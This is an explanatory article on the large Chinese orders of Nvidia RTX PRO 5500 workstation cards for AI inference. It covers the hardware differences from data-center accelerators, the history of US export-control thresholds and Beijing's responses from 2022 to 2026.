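# Why ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards for AI

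## The order and the ideas needed to understand it

In October 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies, had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards from the US chipmaker Nvidia. The RTX PRO 5500 is made for workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers, designers and film studios use. The three companies want the cards for artificial intelligence, which firms of their size usually run on data-center accelerators, processors made for AI work in large linked groups.

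Nearly everything known about the orders comes from unnamed people. Two of them gave the number of cards and their total list price of over $35 billion, and a third confirmed parts of the account, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). All three said that Nvidia had told its customers it could not guarantee delivery. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026), citing the same report, adds that Nvidia has promised early samples for December and commercial deliveries only from the first quarter of 2027. Almost all of these orders are therefore unfilled as of early December 2026.

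US export controls partly explain the order. They keep Nvidia's best accelerators out of China, so the RTX PRO 5500 is among the strongest Nvidia products Chinese firms can still get. The rest of the explanation depends on what the companies would use the card for.

### The three companies and their AI services

ByteDance created the short-video apps Douyin and TikTok. Its AI models and its chatbot app are both called Doubao. The app has passed 200 million daily users, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026).

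Alibaba runs the shopping site Taobao and a large cloud business, which rents computing power and AI models to other companies. Its own models are called Qwen, and so is its consumer app. The app offers more than 20 kinds of service, including help with shopping, travel, work and study, according to *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026).

Tencent publishes video games and runs the messaging app WeChat, which had 1,449 million monthly accounts in September 2026, including those on its mainland version, Weixin (results filing, 腾讯控股, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布*, 2026). It develops the Hunyuan (Hy) models and also needs computing power for two assistants. WorkBuddy, an office assistant, has over ten million users a day. Xiaowei, a new assistant inside WeChat, already has 30 million (卫夕指北, *小微日活3000万*, 2026).

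The companies measure the work behind these services in tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. For example, "workstation" might become "work" and "station". A 300-word answer in English is about 400 tokens. In May 2024 the Doubao models processed 120 billion tokens a day. 李 (2026) reported in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*, from a conference of ByteDance's cloud business, Volcengine, that the figure had reached 180 trillion by June 2026. That is about two billion tokens a second. 证券时报 reported in *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) that Volcengine's president, Tan Dai, saw no sign of a slowdown, and that the number of business customers using more than a trillion tokens a year had doubled in six months to over 200.

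Tencent's WorkBuddy alone uses more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or roughly ten million for each daily user. That is far more than a person could read or type, because WorkBuddy is an agent, a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps. At each step, the model may have to process the documents and its own earlier work again. ByteDance's total is hard to compare with Tencent's because it covers a whole family of models, while Tencent's covers a single product. 卫夕指北 points out that many of the models in that product come from other developers. Both totals also come from the companies themselves. Still, they show why agents in particular have made computing power scarce.

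The part of Alibaba that holds its model laboratory and the Qwen apps took in 4.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 and lost 10.5 billion, three times its loss a year earlier. 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that Alibaba attributed the larger loss to more spending on AI and the rising cost of answering the Qwen app's users. 饶 observes that more users and harder tasks mean more tokens, so a popular app may not be profitable. The cost of each token therefore matters a great deal for such a service, and that cost depends partly on the price of the hardware.

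Selling computing power to others is the better business so far. Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 53% in the same quarter, and revenue from outside customers rose 64% (Telecompaper, *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*). ByteDance's revenue from its models was running at $4 billion a year by July (Li, 2026, *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate*). Tencent's cloud revenue grew 35%, partly because, according to its filing, it decided to set aside more computing power for customers who rent models or processors. A processor that Tencent rents out cannot also serve Xiaowei, so its own apps and its paying customers compete for the same machines.

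The companies can afford an order this large. Tencent's capital spending, most of it on computers, data centers and other property, was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, up from 13 billion a year earlier. Alibaba's was 50.5 billion, up 60%. Together they spent close to $20 billion in three months, not counting ByteDance's spending, so an order worth $35 billion at sticker price is large but plausible.

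The companies also don't depend on Nvidia for everything. Alibaba designs accelerators through a subsidiary, T-Head, and told investors in November that it was training the next Qwen model on them, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). However, the newer T-Head designs won't reach mass production until 2027.

### GPUs, training and inference

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. An ordinary computer processor has a modest number of powerful cores suited to working through varied instructions in order, while a GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same operation to different numbers. GPUs were first developed for images, which require a computer to calculate the color of millions of pixels in much the same way. AI models need the same kind of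 hardware because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's workstation cards and data-center accelerators are both built around a GPU.

The numbers in those tables are the model's parameters. Each parameter is an adjustable value that helps determine what the model produces from a given input, and together they store everything the model has learned. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to 程.

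Training sets the parameters. A program feeds text to the model, has it predict the next token, and compares the prediction with the token that follows. It then calculates how a slight change to each parameter would have improved the prediction, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of text. Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of accelerators. Each accelerator handles only some of the text or some of the model, so after every batch they must combine the changes they have calculated before any can continue. A slow connection anywhere in the group delays all the others.

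Inference means running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer requests. The model takes the user's question as a string of tokens and calculates how likely each possible next token is. The system picks one, adds it to the string, and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. Because each person's question can be answered independently, a company can run thousands of copies of a model side by side, each on its own small group of cards, without any copy waiting for another.

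All three of Reuters' sources said that the companies want the RTX PRO 5500 mainly for inference. Stan notes that inference generally needs less computing power than training, which is true when a single answer is compared with a whole training run. Generating 180 trillion tokens a day takes an enormous amount of computing in total, but a company can spread that work over many modest machines, which it cannot easily do with training. Tencent's management made a similar distinction in November 2026, after a new US rule limited the computing power that data centers abroad may provide to Chinese companies. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the next Hunyuan model would take longer to train, but that inference and cloud revenue were unaffected for the time being, according to 卫夕指北.

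### How a workstation card differs from a data-center accelerator

The two kinds of hardware differ more in how they store and move data than in how they calculate. A card's memory capacity is the amount of data it can hold in its own memory, measured in gigabytes (GB). Tencent's Hy4 flash, a model meant to be cheap to run, has 224 billion parameters, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). If each parameter takes up one byte, a common compact format, the model fills 224 GB. NVIDIA lists the RTX PRO 6000, another workstation card in the same line, with 96 GB, so Hy4 flash would need at least three of them. The remaining space would hold the system's running record of each conversation. Qwen4-Max's parameters alone would fill 25 of these cards.

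Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the processor can read and write that memory, in gigabytes per second (GB/s). It often limits how fast an answer appears, because the GPU has to read the parameters again for each new token. If a model has 30 GB of parameters and the card reads 1,500 GB/s, the card can read them all 50 times a second, so one user can get at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the chip calculates. Serving several users together raises the total output, since one pass through the parameters can yield a token for each of them. Some models need less bandwidth because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Hy4 flash uses 12 billion of its 224 billion, but the selection changes from token to token, so the cards still need enough memory to hold the whole model.

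Workstation cards and accelerators use different types of memory. A workstation card uses GDDR, which comes as separate chips on the circuit board around the GPU. Each chip has only a few dozen data lines, which run at very high speed. An accelerator normally uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of thin memory chips stacked on top of each other, connected vertically through the silicon, and mounted right next to the GPU in the same package. Over such short distances, a manufacturer can fit a thousand or more data lines for each stack, so the accelerator can read its memory several times as fast as a workstation card can. But HBM is expensive and hard to make, and mounting it requires specialized packaging, while GDDR chips need only an ordinary circuit board.

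When a model needs more than one card, the interconnect, the link over which cards exchange data, also matters. Workstation cards use PCIe, the standard slot for a computer's plug-in boards. Nvidia's accelerators have NVLink, which the company developed to connect GPUs directly. Moving 60 GB from one card to another takes about a second over the PCIe connection of a current workstation card, and less than a tenth of a second over the NVLink of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, introduced in 2024.

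The link also limits how many cards can usefully work on the same task. NVLink joins eight accelerators in a typical server and up to 72 in a rack, tightly enough that they behave in many ways like one very large GPU. Faster networks between racks extend the group to the thousands that training requires. Alibaba offers a comparable group of its own chips, called a "supernode", which can run models of more than two trillion parameters, according to 饶. For workstations, NVIDIA describes up to four cards in one machine. A server can hold more, but if they all work on a single model over PCIe, they spend a larger share of their time waiting for each other's results as cards are added. Small groups that each run a separate copy of the model avoid most of that delay.

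Cooling is the most visible difference between workstation cards and accelerators, and the easiest to get around. A workstation card has its own fans because it sits in a case under a desk, and it has sockets for monitors. Accelerators rely on the server and the building for cooling, with strong fans at the front of the machine or, in the densest racks, with liquid. Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 6000 in both styles. Two desktop versions have fans and draw 600 or 300 watts, while a server version has only metal fins and relies on the air that the server blows through them. All three have the same 96 GB of GDDR memory and the same PCIe connection, and Nvidia lists inference first among the server version's data-center uses. Nvidia therefore already encourages the use of chips of this class in data centers, though it presents the server version as a product for ordinary businesses, whereas ByteDance,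 Alibaba and Tencent run some of the largest AI services in the world.

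## 2022 to early 2026: how US rules came to limit chips by computing power, memory speed and purpose

The US government controls China's access to AI chips mainly through export licenses, which permit the sale of a controlled item to a particular country or buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, sets numerical limits that determine which chips need a license. Nvidia can sell as many chips as it likes below those limits but needs official approval for each sale above them. The bureau changed its measurements several times between 2022 and 2026, usually after Nvidia had designed a chip to fit just below the previous limits.

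### October 2022: computing power and interconnect speed

The bureau imposed the first limits by letter. In late August 2022 it notified Nvidia and its US rival AMD that certain exports were restricted, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). US regulations let the bureau impose a license requirement on a single company by informing it, without publishing anything. Nvidia's letter named the A100, then the company's standard AI accelerator, and its successor, the H100.

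In October, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a public rule, added entry 3A090 to the list of controlled goods. The entry still governs AI chips. A chip needed a license for China if it both could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips and had a computing power score of at least 4,800. Sellers calculated the score by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it was working on.

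Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on the same scale. AI chips typically run twice as fast when they work with numbers half as long, which are less precise. The bureau's example was a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both come to 4,800, so a maker cannot lower a chip's score by quoting the slower figure.

The interconnect condition reflected the bureau's concern about supercomputers and large AI systems, which it said China was using for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Such systems need thousands of chips that exchange data quickly. The bureau explicitly excluded traffic between a chip and its working memory from the 600 GB/s threshold, so the rule did not limit memory bandwidth, which matters greatly for inference. Most applications to sell the controlled chips to China faced a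 "presumption of denial", meaning officials would normally refuse them.

The A100 only just reached both limits. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992 (312 × 16), and its NVLink connection runs at exactly 600 GB/s. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but a 400 GB/s link. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the H100 with the link cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800 kept the H100's computing power for AI, which is about three times the A100's. A chip needed a license only if it reached both limits, so the slower link alone exempted the A800 and H800.

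A slower link between accelerators hampers training, but engineers can partly compensate by reducing the data the accelerators exchange. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which rivaled leading US models at the time, on 2,048 H800s.

### October 2023: total processing performance and performance density

A year later, the bureau said it had learned that some chips below its limits could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it controlled (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The new rule dropped interconnect speed as a test, so the A800 and H800 now needed a license because of their computing power alone (Hsiao, 2023). The rule was due to take effect on November 17, but Nvidia disclosed in October that the government had ordered it to comply at once for its main data-center products.

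The bureau also renamed and tightened the measure of computing power, because companies had told it that there were several ways to calculate the old one. Total processing performance (TPP) counts multiply-accumulate operations, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. This is the basic step in an AI model's calculations. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers multiplied

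The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately in their data sheets, so one can multiply the advertised number of operations per second by the bit length. If number formats give different results, the highest one counts.

The H200, a later relative of the H100 with more and faster memory, performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. Its TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16, or 15,832, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which the chip can reach when many of the numbers are zeros that it can skip, but the bureau uses the lower speed for ordinary tables of numbers.

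The other new measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H200's main chip covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. The bureau added this measure to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. If a designer cuts a chip with a TPP of 8,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres into quarters, each quarter has a TPP of only 2,000, well below 4,800, but its density is still 10. Only the area made with advanced transistors counts, so adding cheap silicon doesn't lower the density. A maker has to spread the computing power over a larger piece of expensive silicon or reduce the computing power.

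The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limits in tiers. Exporting a data-center chip to China requires a license if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Exporters of somewhat weaker data-center chips need only notify the government in advance. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which contains the full text of the entry, keeps these thresholds, and the H200 rule of January 2026 did not change them.

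| TPP and performance density | Designed or marketed for data centers | Other chips |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | License | Advance notice |
| TPP of 1,600 to under 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | License | No requirement under 3A090 |
| TPP of 2,400 to under 4,800, density of 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice | No requirement under 3A090 |
| TPP of 1,600 to under 2,400, density of 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice | No requirement under 3A090 |
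| Anything lower | No requirement under 3A090 | No requirement under 3A090 |

The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to many more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. The bureau cited reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and running them in data centers abroad.

### Chips made for other purposes

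The right-hand column of the table matters most for a workstation card. The bureau feared that, as ordinary graphics chips improved, its new limits would cover more and more products unrelated to large AI systems. It therefore added a note to 3A090 that excludes a chip, whatever its performance density, if it is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and its TPP is below 4,800. The exclusion also applies to equipment that contains the chip, so a graphics card or computer is not controlled merely because its chip has a high performance density.

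A product's purpose can decide whether it needs a license. Nvidia's L4, a small accelerator for data centers, and its RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, use the same chip design, AD104, which covers about 295 square millimetres. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, the L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, so it needs a license for China. The RTX 4070 Ti runs the design faster, with a TPP of about 2,560 and a density of 8.7, but it needs no license under 3A090 because Nvidia designed and sells it for games.

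The exclusion ends at a TPP of 4,800, even for a product that no one would put in a data center. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285. For China, Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090 D, which has about a tenth fewer active processing units and a TPP of roughly 4,700. Nvidia could have tried to keep selling the original under the advance-notice procedure, which requires a written purchase order and excludes military buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security and other agencies have 25 days to object to a notice. The bureau's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* limits each notice to six items and one end user, which makes the procedure awkward for a product that shops sell to the public.

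The exclusion depends on what the maker designed and marketed the chip for, not on where the buyer installs it. On the note's wording alone, workstation cards would therefore not need a license even if a cloud company filled a data center with them. However, the entry defines neither "designed" nor "marketed". If a manufacturer knowingly sells most of its output of a workstation card to cloud companies, officials could argue that it is marketing the card for data centers. For the notice procedure, the bureau asks sellers for a data sheet or other documents that show how they designed and marketed the product, so a maker's own brochures are likely to be important evidence.

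An excluded chip may still need a license under a different entry, or because of who will use it and for what. Since 2022, sellers have also needed a license for many weaker chips if they know the chips will go into a supercomputer in China. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. A large enough group of graphics cards could reach that speed, so sellers still have to consider how the cards will be used.

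### April 2025: the H20 and the limit on memory bandwidth

The 2023 rule was based on how fast a chip calculates and still did not take into account how fast it reads its memory. Nvidia took full advantage of this with the H20, its next accelerator for China. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the middle tier begins. Its density is about 2.9, also just below the 3.2 threshold for chips with a lower TPP. Nvidia therefore did not even have to give notice before selling it.

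The H20 has 15% of the H200's computing power, but its memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s, 83% of the H200's. It also has the full 900 GB/s NVLink connection, which Nvidia had slowed in the H800. It is therefore weak for training but good for inference, which often depends more on memory bandwidth than on computing power.

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia it would need a license to sell the H20 to China. According to the company's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 inventory and materials it could no longer use.

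The filing gave no numerical limits. The figure of 1,400 GB/s comes from a Financial Times report that April about Intel, which had told Chinese customers that it too now needed licenses. The requirement covered chips with at least 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, at least 1,100 GB/s of bandwidth to other chips, or at least 1,700 GB/s of the two combined. Later press reports gave the same memory limit for Nvidia, although analysts at the investment bank Jefferies had at first estimated it at 1,700 to 1,800 GB/s. Only the memory limit matters for a workstation card, because a current PCIe connection carries about 128 GB/s in both directions together, so a card just below 1,400 GB/s also stays well below the combined limit.

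The 1,400 GB/s limit appears only in letters to companies. The February 2025 text of 3A090 has no bandwidth limit for processors, and the January 2026 rule did not add the 1,400 GB/s figure. The entry does restrict HBM, the fast stacked memory in accelerators, if a stack transfers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, but only when the memory is sold by itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted HBM that is already packaged with a processor, as it is in the H20. Without the letters, the H20 would have remained free of license requirements.

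The government can issue a letter quickly and target one product, but outsiders can't check its terms. The letter binds only the company that receives it, and the government can change it without public notice. Its limits are therefore less certain than published ones for a company planning to make a new card for China.

The government soon softened its position on the H20 but kept the license requirement. In July 2025 Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licenses, and in August President Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

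### January 2026: licenses for the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump went further and announced that the United States would allow sales to China of the much stronger H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, as saying that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

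On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The H200 still needs a license, and officials may still refuse it. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X is much closer to them, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, according to Introl.

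This brought the speed of a processor's memory into the published rules. Their 6,500 GB/s threshold determines which license applications are considered on their merits, whereas the reported 1,400 GB/s threshold in the letters determines whether a company needs a license at all. The bureau's definition of memory bandwidth covers GDDR, the memory in graphics cards, as well as HBM.

Several conditions protect American buyers. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any US order for its advanced chips or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve US customers. The rule also caps exports at half of the computing power the company has shipped to US customers in the same product since its launch. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China.

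Other conditions concern the Chinese customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and must describe how the customer will secure the site and check its clients' identities. If the customer rents out computing power, the exporter must also list the intended remote users in China and seven other countries or territories, including Russia and Iran. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all run cloud businesses, so exporters applying to sell to them could have to list many users.

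Cloud companies also cannot share the parameters of a model trained on the chips with any user not named in the license application, unless the bureau agrees. Alibaba has released many Qwen models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would prevent it from doing the same with a model trained on licensed H200s. Using the chips only for inference would avoid this.

Before export, a laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips match the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters there and no financial stake in the buyer or seller. The more lenient review applies only to exports from US territory. Since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the H200's processor, the finished product has to pass through the United States on its way to China. This gives the government a way to collect its share, although the rule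 does not mention a fee. The day before the rule took effect, Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the country.

Case-by-case review does not extend to Chinese companies' operations outside China. If ByteDance wanted H200s for a data center in Southeast Asia, its application would still face a presumption of denial. The bureau expected only about 100 additional applications a year. In October 2026 Reuters still described the H200 as subject to case-by-case review and licensing conditions. Deliveries to Chinese buyers also depended on Beijing.

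### Why the B300 remains barred

The B300 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, and exceeds both limits in the January 2026 rule. It can perform more than 13,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of over 50,000, while the limit is 21,000. It reads its memory at about 8,000 GB/s, while the limit is 6,500 GB/s. The exclusion for chips not made for data centers doesn't apply either, because Nvidia makes the B300 for data centers.

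An application to sell it to China would therefore face the presumption of denial that has applied to the most powerful chips since 2022. Officials could still grant a license as an exception, because the policy is not an absolute ban. But when Trump announced the H200 arrangement, he expressly excluded Blackwell, and Reuters reported in October 2026 that Nvidia still could not sell the B300 to Chinese buyers.

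## 2025 to summer 2026: why the firms passed over a similar card, and what changed

Nvidia had already offered Chinese companies the RTX 6000D, a card much like the RTX PRO 5500, but few of them wanted it. It began shipping in September 2025. Over the following year, the stronger chips the companies were waiting for mostly did not arrive, while their need for computing power multiplied.

### The RTX 6000D

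Nvidia was planning the card within weeks of losing its H20 sales in April 2025. In May, The Express Tribune (2025) carried a Reuters report that mass production of a new processor for China could start as early as June. Two people expected it to cost between $6,500 and $8,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for the H20. It was cheaper because it was weaker and easier to make, with GDDR7 graphics memory instead of the H20's HBM.

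The finished card belonged to the Blackwell generation, cost about 50,000 yuan ($7,000) and had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025). That is 2 GB/s below the limit reported in April. Its unrestricted counterpart, the RTX PRO 6000, has a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s. Benchmark listings from the time showed the Chinese version with 84 GB of memory, 12 GB less than the RTX PRO 6000. Some news reports call the Chinese version the RTX Pro 6000D.

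Two people who knew about the companies' purchasing discussions told Reuters that some major technology firms had decided not to order the RTX 6000D because it was expensive for what it did. In tests, samples were slower than Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card. US rules bar the RTX 5090 from China because its computing power exceeds the TPP limit of 4,800, but unofficial traders there sold it for less than half the price of the RTX 6000D.

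The RTX 5090 gaming card has only 32 GB of memory, so a large model needs more RTX 5090s than RTX 6000Ds. A model that fills 224 GB, such as Tencent's later Hy4 flash, would fit on three RTX 6000Ds for 150,000 yuan or on eight RTX 5090s for less than 200,000. The eight gaming cards would have more than three times the combined memory bandwidth of the three RTX 6000Ds, although they would lose some of that advantage by exchanging data over PCIe.

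The H20 was also better value for inference. At the reported prices, memory bandwidth cost about $5 per GB/s in an RTX 6000D and $2.50 to $3 in an H20. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were still waiting to hear whether Nvidia would process their H20 orders. They also hoped Washington would approve the B30A, a Blackwell accelerator Nvidia had planned for China. Reuters expected it to perform up to six times as well as the H20 for twice the price. A company that expected either chip within a few months had little reason to fill its servers with RTX 6000Ds.

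Financial analysts had expected far more demand. In August 2025, JPMorgan forecast that Nvidia would have about 1.5 million RTX 6000Ds made in the second half of the year. Morgan Stanley's forecast in July had been two million. At $7,000 each, those cards would have brought in $10 billion to $14 billion.

### The internet regulator's instruction

On September 17, 2025, a day after Reuters described the weak demand, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had told large technology companies to stop testing the RTX 6000D and cancel their orders. The regulator did not publish the instruction, but the Financial Times cited three sources, and Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) gave the same account from its own unnamed sources.

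The instruction was narrower than the first headlines suggested. Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) noted in a correction that the Financial Times had soon removed a reference to "all" Nvidia AI chips from its story. The companies named in the coverage included ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine.

Several companies had told Nvidia they would buy tens of thousands of the cards, and some had started testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers. These plans can still be consistent with the lukewarm demand that Reuters described, because even if five companies had each ordered 50,000 cards, the total would have been only a sixth of JPMorgan's forecast.

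Pressure from Beijing may also have weakened demand before the instruction. Chinese authorities had already summoned Tencent and ByteDance to explain their H20 purchases, and had raised concerns about information security. On September 15 Beijing accused Nvidia of breaking China's anti-monopoly law. Companies under that pressure had reason to hold off buying whatever they thought of the price, so the explanation from the purchasing discussions is probably incomplete.

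The government wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips instead. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) links the instruction to Beijing's support for domestic designers such as Huawei and Cambricon, which had started to catch up with Nvidia. In October the Financial Times reported that customs officers were checking shipments at major ports for Nvidia's AI chips, including the RTX 6000D.

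### What became of the H20 and H200

The US government began issuing licenses for the H20 in August 2025, but shipments had not restarted by mid-September, partly because Nvidia and the government had not settled how the company would pay the government its share of the revenue. Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) reports that Chinese resistance to the H20 had already led Nvidia to leave China out of its third-quarter sales forecast.

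Nvidia later reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the three months to late October 2025, down from $4.6 billion in the three months to late April. At the prices Reuters gave, $50 million would buy at most 5,000 chips. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said large orders had not come through because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

Chinese companies were much keener on the H200. In December 2025, soon after President Trump agreed to allow exports, their orders exceeded Nvidia's output and Nvidia considered adding capacity, according to LexisNexis' *Nvidia considers increasing H200 chip output due to robust China demand*.

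This time Beijing caused much of the delay. Reuters reported in mid-January 2026 that Chinese authorities had told customs officers not to let the H200 into the country. Two weeks later it reported that Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, subject to conditions. In late February, Nvidia told investors that Washington had licensed small quantities for Chinese customers, but that it had not yet earned anything from them and did not know whether China would let any in.

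Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-center chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, a claim Reuters repeated in October 2026. That claim would be hard to reconcile with deliveries of hundreds of thousands of H200s, so the January approval probably did not lead to shipments on that scale.

Nvidia had no more success with the B30A, a Blackwell accelerator. The White House said in November 2025 that it was not interested in selling Blackwell accelerators to China at that time. According to Stan's summary of the Reuters account, two sources said hopes for stronger chips faded as the restrictions stayed in place and computing power remained scarce.

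Black-market prices show how scarce these chips had become. By June 2026, smuggled Nvidia AI chips in China had more than doubled in price, Chinese traders told the Financial Times, as cited in TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). Their example was the DGX B300, a server with eight B300 accelerators, which had cost four million yuan six months earlier. Stricter enforcement against smugglers also raises these prices, so they don't measure demand alone.

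### Chinese accelerators

Turning away Nvidia's chips was practical for Beijing only if Chinese ones could replace them. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that regulators had questioned domestic chipmakers and concluded that Chinese processors now matched or exceeded the Nvidia products that US rules allowed into China.

The published specifications partly support this. Huawei's main accelerator at the time, the Ascend 910C, combines two processor chips in one package and performs about 780 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, five times the H20's speed and about four-fifths of the H200's. Its memory bandwidth is about 3,200 GB/s, less than the H20's 4,000 but more than twice the RTX 6000D's. Alibaba's T-Head had an accelerator with 96 GB of HBM and a 700 GB/s interconnect, and Chinese state television compared this accelerator with the H20.

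Chinese manufacturers could not make enough AI chips. A US official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei would produce no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips alone in 2026, and that Cambricon planned to make 500,000 accelerators. Buyers across China would have to share whatever the factories delivered. *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that domestic production of AI chips had doubled in 2026 but still could not meet demand from the largest technology companies.

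Manufacturing equipment is one bottleneck. The most advanced chip factories print the finest patterns with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it has never been allowed to ship them to China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines that have to print some layers in several passes, which takes longer and can cause more defects. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that only about 20% of the chips SMIC made for Cambricon's most advanced products worked. Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, also names limited access to advanced chipmaking tools as a reason Chinese companies struggle to close the gap with their US competitors.

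HBM is another problem. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and in December 2024 the US government restricted its sale to China. Chinese accelerator makers relied on stockpiles while domestic memory companies learned to make HBM. Workstation cards avoid this problem because they use GDDR.

Nvidia also has an advantage in software. Developers have written AI programs for CUDA, its programming platform, since 2007, and every recent Nvidia GPU can run them, from gaming cards to the B300. To move a model to Huawei's Ascend chips, developers have to rewrite or replace the code that depends on CUDA, then work out why some of the new code runs slowly or fails. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems. DeepSeek still used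 Ascend for inference, which is easier to move because the calculations are simpler and far fewer chips have to work together.

Software was therefore a smaller obstacle for the work the three companies planned, and that obstacle was shrinking. By November 2026 Alibaba was even training its next Qwen model on its own chips. For inference, the shortage of Chinese accelerators probably mattered more than their quality.

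### The growth of demand

ByteDance's Doubao models processed more than 30 trillion tokens a day at the end of September 2025, the month the RTX 6000D began shipping. The total passed 50 trillion in December and reached 180 trillion in June 2026. That was about a sixfold increase in nine months, while Chinese chip production doubled in a year. The need for hardware grew more slowly than token use because engineers keep finding ways to get more tokens out of each chip, but those gains would have had to be very large to cancel out the increase.

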